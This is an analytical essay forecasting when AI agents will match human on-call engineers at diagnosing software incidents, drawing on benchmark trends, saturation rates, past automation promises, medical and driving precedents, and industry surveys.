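The failure he describes involves a cache of intermediate results. Servers store these results while a model writes an answer, so that they don't have to reprocess all the text so far for each new word. If they lose the cache, they must reprocess many prompts at once. On a graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. The failure causes the extra requests, but when Claude is shown such a graph, it says that demand has risen and Anthropic needs more servers.

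Palcuie had corrected this mistake six or seven times. A written note about the cache fixes that one case, but he expects the model to make the same kind of mistake in the other 99 cases. He also worries that a new colleague would believe the model's explanation, which sounds reasonable and which the graph seems to support.

Claude found a cause in the fraud case, so its weakness is narrower than a general inability to reason about causes. The fraud left distinctive facts, and each query turned up another one. In the lost cache case, the graph shows two lines moving together, and their timing doesn't show which change caused the other. To tell which, an engineer has to know how the system works or remember the last time this happened.

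The talk is nine months old, and agents have since improved a great deal on SREGym-Lite. But Cognition's engineers reported in October that agents still stop at the first plausible cause, so Palcuie's criticism probably still holds.

Palcuie expects progress. He adapts carmakers' scale for self-driving to incident response. People and AI now share the work, which he puts at level 3, and at level 4 AI would respond without people. (On Google's scale, an agent already acts alone at L3.) A level 5 agent could join any team and learn its systems unaided, which he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI). As evidence that models will keep improving, he cites METR's chart of time horizons, which is based on tidier tasks than the ones he describes.

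### What incident researchers doubt

Some well-informed sceptics are more concerned about what happens to the systems around agents than about whether agents can diagnose failures. In *Life comes at you fast*, published on Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein writes that he doesn't expect AI to improve reliability. One of his reasons is saturation, which in engineering means that a system runs out of a resource it needs.

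His example is GitHub, where programmers store and review code. AI has sharply increased the number of changes people submit, and each change can involve storage, search, permissions, notifications and several databases. GitHub probably has to redesign parts of its system to cope. Until then, it runs close to its limits and has more outages, and dealing with them leaves engineers less time for the redesign.

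Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google describe the same pressure. They write that organizations are aiming for up to a fourfold increase in productivity from AI coding tools, and that human review cannot keep pace. If code and incidents both grew fourfold, a team that had 100 incidents a month would have 400, and agents would need to handle 300 of them to leave engineers with the same number as before. Those remaining 100 would also be harder on average, because agents would have handled the easier ones.

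None of this contradicts a forecast of equal skill, because agents could match engineers at diagnosis while services fail more often than they do today. Outage figures are therefore a poor way to judge whether agents have become good at finding causes.

Hochstein's account of an April 2026 outage at the social network Bluesky gives a better idea of the skill agents would have to match. One program looked up thousands of items at a time in a cache on the same machine and opened a new connection for almost every item. Each connection needs a temporary port number. Linux has about 28,000 available by default and keeps each one reserved for around a minute after the connection closes, so two or three large requests in quick succession could use them all.

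The log showed only that an address was already in use. Hochstein admits he would have thought two programs were trying to listen on the same port, but Jim Calabro, a Bluesky engineer, understood that the ports had run out. The engineers then worked around the problem by letting the program use additional local addresses, each with its own supply of ports.

A current model might do well on the first half of this, since the Linux manual lists both meanings of the error. Finding the workaround is harder, and benchmarks with a fixed list of permitted answers hardly measure that ability.

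Hochstein has a separate objection that bears on full on-call parity. According to daily.dev, a site that summarizes articles for programmers, he argues that any single agent is prone to fixate on one explanation, so a response will always need several agents or people. They have to keep each other informed about what they believe, what they have tried and what state the system is in. In his view, no AI SRE product attempts this coordination. Cognition's second agent, which reviews the first agent's reasoning, partly addresses fixation but does little to help coordinate an outage in which thirty people from five teams are changing things at once.

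#### Small errors over many steps

Niall Murphy co-edited Google's first book on site reliability engineering. In the slides for his conference talk *What do we do, now that we’re happy?*, Murphy (2025) gives arguments for and against an "AGI SRE" being more than a theoretical idea. The arguments in favor include AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the enormous sums that companies are spending. He also warns that nearly everyone thinks their own specialty is safe from automation, much as most drivers rate themselves above average, so engineers should discount their own doubts somewhat.

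The best-defined argument on the other side, which Murphy credits to Utkarsh Kanwat, is that 95% accuracy per step isn't good enough when an agent has to succeed at many steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent would complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The formula's arithmetic is right, but the assumption behind it often fails for diagnosis, because an agent that searches the wrong log can search another, and most of its steps only read data. In SREGym, agents typically took about two dozen such steps, and the best still diagnosed most of the faults. The formula is a much better fit for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database or rebuilding a live environment. If this argument is right, agents should match engineers at finding causes well before companies can safely let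 them carry out long repairs alone.

Murphy thinks a wide range of outcomes is possible, but that some consequences are likely in any case. He summarizes the overall effect on one slide as "Easy things easier, hard things impossible". He expects more code, more unusual failures, fewer staff and greater dependence on a few central platforms that all respond to trouble in the same way.

#### Engineers may lose practice

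Murphy also expects deskilling, as do many others. InfoQ (2026) relates the problem to decades of research on the "ironies of automation," in which more automation can weaken the human skills a company needs when automation fails. InfoQ recommends regular drills and simulations. J. Paul Reed, who works on incident response at the financial company Chime, discussed the subject in a March 2026 talk, *The Ironies of AI²*.

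Palcuie describes how the loss would happen. Senior engineers are good at incidents because they have handled many. If Claude finds the error and suggests undoing a release, an engineer who approves the suggestion learns very little. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they would have practiced on. Engineers who are no longer woken by a fault also have less reason to fix it permanently.

Yildiz is less worried about this. He compares it to the arrival of programming languages that manage memory automatically, after which most programmers needed only a general understanding of the layer below. Murphy says the disagreement is about whether diagnosis is more like long division or surgery. People can forget long division without much harm because calculators don't fail in ways that require it. Surgery seems the closer comparison for now because agents fail most on the incidents where experience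 counts.

Deskilling also complicates predicting when agents will match engineers, because the engineers are the standard. If engineers get worse through lack of practice, agents could match them in 2030 without being as good as a skilled engineer was in 2025. A trial would need to report absolute results for both agents and engineers to reveal this.

### Gartner's 85%

Cast AI's *Download the Gartner Market Guide for AI Site Reliability Engineering Tooling* (2026) gives a fuller wording of Gartner's forecast that 85% of enterprises will use AI SRE tooling "to optimize operations" and meet reliability demands by 2029, up from less than 5% in 2025. Gartner's guide names both Cast AI and Komodor, the subject of IT Brief New Zealand's article, as vendors, and both benefit from the figure. Gartner's own public announcement of a webinar on the subject, *AI, Autonomy, and Architects* (2026), does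 not include the figure.

An enterprise would count toward the 85% even if its tool only collected charts for an engineer to read. Companies often adopt imperfect tools that are cheap and save some effort. The saving may be modest, judging by the 10% gain in Google's randomized test.

The starting figure also depends on what counts as an AI SRE tool. Atlassian's *2025 State of AI Incident Management Report* (2025) covers more than 500 developers and IT staff in the United States. Most were already using AI in incident management in the same year that Gartner puts adoption below 5%. Gartner presumably means a narrower class of products, while Atlassian may have counted anyone whose software summarizes alerts. The forecast could therefore come true partly because vendors relabel existing products.

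Gartner doesn't present its forecast as one of agents matching engineers' skill. Gartner's *Innovation Insight* (2025) calls the coming arrangement "AI-augmented", and the webinar gives human "reliability architects" a critical role in governing the agents. Gartner (2026) expects companies that choose tools for operations alone to get better at fixing incidents without making their systems more reliable. This key finding from the guide, reprinted by NeuBird, another vendor, resembles Hochstein's doubts.

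### What engineers tell pollsters

Surveys of people who run software services show broad enthusiasm for AI help with diagnosis and less for agents that take action. Companies that sell monitoring or incident software sponsored all of the larger surveys, and the questions are mostly about what people want or already do, so the results are poor evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2030.

Grafana Labs collected 1,363 responses to its *Observability Survey* between October 2025 and January 2026, through its own channels and at industry events. Respondents rated how valuable various uses of AI would be. According to Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), 91% saw value in help with root causes and 77% in autonomous action, including those who answered "somewhat valuable". Only 49% called autonomous action very valuable or critical, and 15% were skeptical of it, compared with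 4% to 5% for the other uses.

The smallest companies were the most doubtful. At companies with up to 100 employees, 35% were skeptical of autonomous action or saw no value in it, compared with 16% at companies with more than 1,000. This is surprising because small companies have the fewest people to share on-call duty. Perhaps large companies have more routine alerts to hand over and more safeguards in place for when an agent makes a mistake.

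PagerDuty (2026) surveyed a more senior group of 1,000 business leaders, IT decision-makers and senior developers in seven markets, including 360 in the United States. The 62% who expect an even mix of human and AI work may have had very different things in mind. An agent that reads logs, drafts updates for customers and writes the postmortem could easily do half the work on an incident without identifying the cause. In the same survey, 44% said they require human involvement when AI repairs systems that customers use.

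In an earlier PagerDuty survey of 1,500 executives, 79% of those whose companies had deployed several agents believed that the complexity AI creates would outgrow the staff available to manage it, compared with 57% of those whose companies had none. This doesn't show that using agents caused the concern, because companies with more complex systems may be more likely to deploy them.

Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that people verify 69% of the decisions that AI agents make, and that 45% of organizations have trouble defining when an agent may act without approval. F5's *Your next SRE might be a machine* (2026) reports that 66% of organizations let AI adjust policies and configurations automatically to meet their service targets. These findings seem to conflict, but they could both be true because some automatic adjustments require no diagnosis. For example, software could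 add machines when traffic rose long before language models existed.

So far, engineers haven't reported less toil, meaning repetitive manual work. Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026) has for years asked reliability engineers how much of their work is toil. The reported share fell gradually from 2020 to 2024 but rose in 2025. According to APMdigest, the latest edition is based on 418 responses from July and August 2025. Most of the agents discussed here weren't yet on sale then, so the next editions will be a better test of whether agents reduce toil.

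NeuBird AI (2026) reports that 78% of teams had at least one incident in which no alert fired and a customer noticed first. This suggests a gap in several of these plans, because an agent that starts work when an alert arrives can't help with such incidents, however good it is at diagnosis. NeuBird sells such an agent, and its chief executive, Gou Rao, expects engineers to move toward setting monitoring standards and deciding which actions agents may take alone. Better monitoring would close some of the gap, and under Rao's forecast it would remain a human job.

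### Forecasts of general AI

Some forecasts about AI in general imply much faster progress than any of the forecasts about incidents. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, the news site Digg reported. If a system with general human abilities arrived by then, test parity by 2030 would be very likely. Murphy says his own expectations apply only to the time before AGI.

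AGI would not automatically bring the later milestones. Even a capable new hire needs access to a company's systems, time to learn how they fail, and a record of good decisions before handling an outage alone. An AGI might learn much faster, but companies would still decide how quickly to extend its permissions, and the surveys suggest that many would be slow.

Legg's forecast has the advantage of being the only one with a probability. A comparable forecast about incidents might give the probability that a trial published before 2031 will show agents matching skilled engineers in a blind comparison. The forecaster would have to estimate both how good agents will be and whether a company will pay for the trial and publish the result. Few companies have released even a simple accuracy rate, so a company funding and publishing such a trial could easily be less likely than agents becoming good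 enough to match engineers.

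## What dates do past rates and past predictions suggest?

One way to forecast is to ignore the details of a case and ask how similar cases turned out. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes writing a school curriculum with colleagues who, like him, expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. Forecasters call the comparable teams the reference class and their record the base rate.

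Diagnosis agents belong to several reference classes, and the dates these suggest differ by more than a decade. One class is AI systems taking tests, and agents went from 45% to 100% on SREGym-Lite in about three months. Another is attempts to automate operations, which have been promised repeatedly since 2011 but not yet delivered. Test scores are the right guide if model ability is holding agents back, but the history of automation is a better one if the obstacles are trust, access and unfamiliar failures.

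### Growth on the same test

The narrowest reference class is an agent's own record on one test. A straight line fitted to percentage scores would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters usually convert a score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which are zero at 50% and have no upper limit. On this scale, the step from 80% to 90% is twice as large as the step from 50% to 60%.

The target below is 90%, which is a stand-in, because no engineers have taken these tests. For OpenRCA, the calculation starts from the 11.34% that Xu and colleagues published in January 2025 and the 34.9% that Anthropic reported about 12.5 months later:

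- January 2025: ln(0.1134 ÷ 0.8866) = −2.06
- February 2026: ln(0.349 ÷ 0.651) = −0.62
- Gain: 1.43 in 12.5 months, or 0.115 a month
- Target: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20
- Time remaining: (2.20 + 0.62) ÷ 0.115 ≈ 25 months, which gives early 2028

On ITBench-AA, the best score rose from 47% to 56.2% in six months. In log-odds, it rose from −0.12 to 0.25, or 0.062 a month. At that rate, it would gain the remaining 1.95 needed to reach 90% in about 32 months, by mid-2029.

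The first line predicted an OpenRCA score of about 52% by August 2026, but the best general agent that Huang and colleagues tested that month scored 46.1%. The same model scored only 36.8% in the original harness, so progress fell further below the prediction when the harness was held constant.

Those August figures also need adjusting, because Huang and colleagues tested only the last fifth of the cases and averaged the three systems equally, although the telecom system has 51 of OpenRCA's 335 failures and the marketplace has 148. Weighting the systems by number of failures lowers the 46.1% to about 43%. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 43.9% across the three systems. Its agent uses ordinary code to search for anomalies and give the model short summaries of the evidence.

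| Latest score used | Score | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, original harness, February 2026 | 34.9% | Early 2028 |
| GLM-5.2, original harness, August 2026 | 36.8% | Mid-2029 |
| GLM-5.2 in Codex, August 2026 | 46.1% | Mid-2028 |
| GLM-5.2 in Codex, weighted by size | 43.3% | Late 2028 |
| EviRCA, September 2026 | 43.9% | Late 2028 |
| GPT-5.5 after learning from past incidents, August 2026 | 58.0% | Late 2027 |

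The six lines look close together partly because they all start from the same score in January 2025 and share a long interval.

#### How much two points can mislead

Shorter intervals give very different dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 12.9% on OpenRCA. A line from the January 2025 score to that one reaches 90% in 2044. A line from Sonnet 4.5's score to that of Opus 4.6, released four months later, reaches 90% in November 2026. That month has passed, and no score in the table is close to 90%.

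ITBench-AA has a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) dates the current leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, to July 9, six weeks after the test's launch. If we date the nine-point rise in the top score by that release, it would reach 90% in February 2027. But no later model had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by late November, so a line through the months since July is flat and never reaches 90%. The rise may also be noise, because with 59 tasks the 95% margin of error on a score of 56.2% is about 13 points, though three attempts at each task reduce it somewhat.

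Progress may also come in jumps. On Bi and colleagues' 90 cleaned cases, general agents fell into two groups, one scoring 60% to 71% and the other 74% to 87%. Twelve of 13 comparisons between models in different groups were statistically significant, but only one of nine within a group was. A trend line will predict too much progress if it is fitted across a jump and too little if it is fitted to a flat period before one. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, was about seven months ahead of the trend across some fifteen tests.

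Changes in how a test is run can also look like progress. Epoch AI upgraded its harness and raised its token limits in February 2026, and the models it retested scored significantly better, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

#### Wrong labels and other ceilings

Ordinary log-odds assume that a perfect agent would score 100%. If some labels are wrong or some causes left no trace, the real maximum is lower. Replacing 1 with a ceiling L gives ln(p/(L−p)), and the February line for OpenRCA then reaches 90% much later:

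| Highest possible score | Date of 90% |
|---|---|
| 100% | Early 2028 |
| 95% | Mid-2028 |
| 92% | Early 2029 |
| 90% | Never |

Nobody knows which row is right. Bi and colleagues screened 542 public test cases, including some from OpenRCA, and rejected 56 (about 10%) because neither a model nor an automatic check found evidence of the fault. Gopal and Krishnan report a more encouraging result for part of OpenRCA's marketplace, where the labeled component behaved abnormally within a minute of the recorded start in 65 of 70 cases. They treat this as an upper bound because an anomaly in the right place may not be enough to identify the cause.

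Ceilings estimated from test scores can be as unreliable as fitted slopes. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used scores on two well-known tests of knowledge to estimate that results should level off at 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But Anthropic's comparison table lists GPT-5.2 at 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, already above the estimated ceiling.

#### Choosing a different target

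The date depends just as much on the target score. Domain experts averaged 73% on ARFBench, the chart-reading test. If skilled engineers also scored 73% on OpenRCA, the lines ending at 34.9% and 46.1% would reach parity on that test between April and July 2027, about a year before they reach 90%.

Unsupervised work would need a higher target. METR's time horizon is useful here because it has no maximum. On the curve worked out earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on 74% of two-hour tasks. Suppose the curve keeps its shape and the horizon goes on doubling every 135 days or so:

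| Success on two-hour tasks | Horizon needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78 hours | Early 2027 |
| 95% | 270 hours | Late 2027 |
| 99% | 4,200 hours | Early 2029 |

The last horizon is about two years of full-time work, far beyond what METR can measure. METR's tasks are also tidier than incidents. OpenAI's own research tasks are closer to real work. Its estimates for them rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and extending that rise gives 90% in early 2028. This projection also relies on only two points, both of them a company's estimates of its own agents.

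### How long benchmarks take to saturate

We can also estimate a date from how long other tests lasted, rather than by extending the trend on one test. A list of only famous saturated benchmarks would be biased because it would leave out tests that agents haven't beaten. The table therefore includes tests on which agents had not reached 90% by the latest date used. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Verified* gives that test's launch date, and Anthropic reports the scores for τ²-bench (simulated customer service), Cybench (security exercises) and OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer).

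| Test | Launch | Score and date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym-Lite | July 2026, first model listed | 100%, October 2026 | About 3 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | June 2025 | 98.0%, September 2025 | 4 |
| τ²-bench, retail | June 2025 | 91.9%, February 2026 | 8 |
| Cybench, up to 30 attempts | August 2024 | About 100%, February 2026 | 18 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 95.0%, June 2026 | 22 |
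| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | November 2025 | 87.6%, October 2026 | Over 11 |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 80.3%, June 2026 | Over 9 |
| OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 | 72.7%, February 2026 | Over 6 |
| ITBench-AA | May 2026 | 56.2%, November 2026 | Over 6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | October 2026 | 49.1%, November 2026 | Over 1 |
| OpenRCA | January 2025 | 43.9%, September 2026 | Over 20 |

The median for the five tests that passed 90% is eight months, but this is biased low because it leaves out the tests that have not passed yet. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for this by counting each unfinished case for as long as anyone observed it. Applied to all eleven rows, it gives a median of 18 months. If Terminal-Bench's 87.6% counts as saturation, the median falls to 11 months.

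For ITBench-AA, 11 to 18 months from launch means April to November 2027, well before the mid-2029 date that its own growth suggests. If a new test with engineers as a comparison group started in January 2027, the same range would give a date between the end of that year and the middle of 2028. OpenRCA has already taken longer than the median, so it is one of the slower tests.

Larger samples support the general picture. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one family of models had reached 80% on nearly every reasoning test it covered that was released before 2025. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 tests of language models and found nearly half of them saturated, with older tests more often affected. Having experts write a test seemed to help it last, but keeping the answers private did not. The finding about experts matters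 for incident tests, which need experts to check whether each cause is recoverable.

Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models have similar scores that are well below the maximum. Their index of how similar the leading scores are, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.98 for ITBench-AA's top three models, which score between 52.5% and 56.2%. The formula deliberately treats a 59-task test as if it had only about eight tasks, which raises the index, but counting all 59 still gives 0.85. ITBench-AA therefore looks stagnant. A new kind of model or harness could end the stagnation quickly, as reasoning models did on some mathematics tests, but the scores don't show when.

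Even if agents score 90%, some of the work that passes the test would not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found this for bug fixes. For incidents, the equivalent is an answer that names the right component but doesn't tell the engineer enough to repair it.

### Earlier promises of automated operations

Predictions that software would run itself are much older than language models. In February 2011, Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, published a blog post titled *I Don't Want DevOps. I Want NoOps*. In DevOps, developers and operations staff work closely together. Under NoOps, he wrote, "application developers will never have to speak with an operations professional again". Cloud services would supply whatever an application needed.

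Netflix, which soon seemed to prove him right, had automated the supply of machines but moved much of the diagnosis to its developers. In *Ops, DevOps and PaaS (NoOps) at Netflix* (2012), Adrian Cockcroft, then the company's cloud architect, described hundreds of developers who deployed their own code without going through an operations department, and whom the system notified directly when something broke.

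That distinction explains most of what happened to NoOps. Cloud services removed a lot of manual work, such as installing servers and replacing failed disks, and small teams can now run applications that once needed a department. Yet fifteen years later, companies still employ on-call engineers, and Anthropic is hiring them. Gualtieri's definition set no deadline, so we can't judge whether he got the timing wrong.

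In its 2017 market guide to AIOps, the use of machine learning in operations, the analyst firm Gartner predicted that 40% of large enterprises would use big data and machine learning to "support and partially replace" monitoring, service-desk and automation tasks by 2022, up from 5%. It later predicted that the share of large enterprises relying exclusively on AIOps and related monitoring tools would rise from 5% in 2018 to 30% in 2023.

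These predictions are hard to verify. Many companies had bought such tools by 2022, and a tool that only groups duplicate alerts could count as partially replacing a task. Catchpoint's surveys of engineers' toil suggest that the work itself changed less. Gartner has since renamed the category "event intelligence solutions", which describes software that sorts alerts better than it describes software that runs operations.

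Gartner's current forecast for AI SRE tools, from under 5% in 2025 to 85% in 2029, is also much steeper than the 2017 forecast. It requires the log-odds to increase by about 1.2 a year, whereas the 2017 forecast required 0.5. It is unclear whether companies achieved even the slower rate.

We can use this history to estimate roughly when agents will reach full on-call parity, using Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events that have not yet happened. If an event has not happened in n years, the chance that it also will not happen in the next t years is (n + 1)/(n + t + 1). With n = 15 and t = 5, that is 16/21, or 76%, which leaves a 24% chance of full parity by the end of 2031. The chance of parity reaches 50% around 2042.

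The rule assumes that the yearly chance, though unknown, stays constant. This is doubtful, because today's agents can read a log and form a hypothesis, which the tools of 2011 could not do. The class is still useful as a warning against assuming that when a large part of a job disappears, the rest will soon follow.

### From passing a test to working alone

Other fields have already gone from good test results to unsupervised use. Medicine offers some of the clearest dates.

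#### Eye scans and chest X-rays

In late 2016, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google published *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Their system detected this eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as ophthalmologists. Less than a year and a half later, in April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a different company's system, IDx-DR, to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics, IDx-DR correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

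Automating the reading of chest X-rays took longer. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford reported in *CheXNet* (2017) that their model detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. The company Oxipit did not obtain European certification for ChestLink, which writes reports without a radiologist, until 2022. ChestLink reports only the X-rays on which it finds nothing wrong and sends the rest to a person.

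Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would do better within five years. In 2025, the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton had pictured the job as reading images, but radiologists also decide which scans to order, compare them with a patient's history and advise other doctors. On-call engineers likewise do more than find the faulty component.

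#### Self-driving cars

In November 2007, six driverless cars completed the Urban Challenge, a race through mock city streets organized by the US defense research agency DARPA, but they did not yet match human drivers. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, opened a service without drivers to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

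The evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than people came later still. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Nobody could have shown this convincingly before the service began, because serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes millions of miles of driving. Severe outages are rare too, so companies may have to give agents the primary on-call role before anyone can prove that they are good enough for it.

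| Field | Good test result | Unsupervised use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Late 2016 | April 2018, one disease | 1.4 years |
| Chest X-rays | November 2017 | 2022, normal X-rays only | About 4.5 years |
| Driving | November 2007 | October 2020, one area | 13 years |
| Radiology as a whole | November 2017 | Not yet | Over 9 years |

The delay is shortest when the task is narrow and somebody can establish the right answer, as in eye screening or a class of alerts with one familiar cause. A primary on-call shift meets neither condition.

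In operations, unlike in these fields, a company needs no regulator's permission to let an agent restart a program, and it can undo many mistakes in seconds. Google already lets AI Operator act alone on minor incidents, although no one has yet shown test parity. The delays seen in medicine may therefore overestimate the wait for first-responder parity. They are probably more realistic for incidents at a hospital or a bank, where an outage can harm people or attract regulators.

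### Dates for each milestone

The table combines the calculations above. The delays run from a test-parity date between 2027 and mid-2029.

| Milestone | Growth on tests | Time to saturation | Promises of automation | Delay in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test parity | 2027 to mid-2029 | 2027 to mid-2028 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Blind-comparison parity | Not directly; early 2028 if OpenAI's research tasks are comparable | Does not apply | Does not apply | 2027 to late 2030 |
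| First-responder parity | About 2029, if 99% on two-hour tasks is enough | Does not apply | Too vague to give a date | Mid-2028 to late 2033 |
| Full on-call parity | Does not apply | Does not apply | 24% by 2031, 50% by about 2042 | 2036 or later |

The range for test parity excludes 2026 and 2044, which came from lines drawn through very short intervals. For blind comparison, the delay ranges from zero to a year and a half. The upper figure is the delay for eye screening, used here because the IDx-DR trial also tested new cases. The range for first-responder parity uses the delays for eye screening and chest X-rays. For full on-call parity, 2036 is the earliest test-parity date plus the nine-year delay so far in radiology as a whole.

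Saturation dates apply only to test parity, because agents can saturate a test without showing how they perform on fresh incidents. Test scores are an even worse guide to full on-call parity. In OpenRCA, the agent is given the half hour to examine and the number of failures in it, so improvement on that task, however fast, cannot show how an agent would handle an outage it had to notice, explain and repair by itself.

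### What could make this case faster or slower

All these classes assume that the future resembles the past, but AI itself may change the pace. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, so laboratories may develop better models faster. If faster research made monthly progress on OpenRCA 50% faster from December 2026, the line through the 46.1% score would reach 90% in early 2028 instead of mid-2028. Even this large an acceleration saves only about six months, because the original forecast date is already near. Faster progress would matter much more for the later milestones if it also produced agents that cope with unfamiliar failures.

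Training on live incidents could help more directly. ResolveAI's training raised its small model's success rate from 6.9% to 38.8%, a gain of 2.1 in log-odds, or about 19 months of progress at OpenRCA's earlier pace. Most of that gain was probably catching up with strong general models. Huang and colleagues' learning harness raised GPT-5.5 from 44.9% to 58.0% on OpenRCA, equivalent to about five months at that pace. This is probably a fairer estimate of what learning adds, because the harness was added to a strong model and a good general agent.

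In the same study, accuracy with GPT-5.5 rose from about 40% in the first batch of past incidents to about 90% in the last. On later incidents that the harness had not learned from, accuracy averaged 66% over two tests. Experience with a system helps, but less than the rise to 90% suggests.

Companies rarely publish their incidents, which limits how widely that experience can be shared. Gopal and Krishnan's rules still worked when moved from one copy of a marketplace to another with the same layout and kinds of fault, but a bank can't expect the same from rules written for a telecom company. Past incidents also cover only part of the work. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that 36% of incidents with a written troubleshooting guide occurred at least twice, so the other 64% had occurred only once.

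The difficulty may also be shifting from finding evidence to interpreting it. Wang and colleagues gave models evidence that ordinary code had already extracted. This cut the number of tokens by a factor of 15 to 26 and made the same models much more accurate than they were with the older harness. Most of the remaining difficulty was in judging the evidence the models were given. Stronger models have improved less at this than at gathering evidence, so future gains may be smaller than recent ones.

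Finally, real systems grow more complicated as AI writes more of their code and people read less of it, while OpenRCA uses fixed recordings of three systems. If this made real incidents harder by 0.03 in log-odds each month while agents improved by 0.10, an agent that would otherwise reach 90% in mid-2028 would reach it in spring 2029. The 0.03 is invented, and no current benchmark can measure the true figure, because each keeps its faults fixed so that scores from different years are comparable. A company could estimate it by saving a sample of its incidents every year and running one unchanged agent on all of them.
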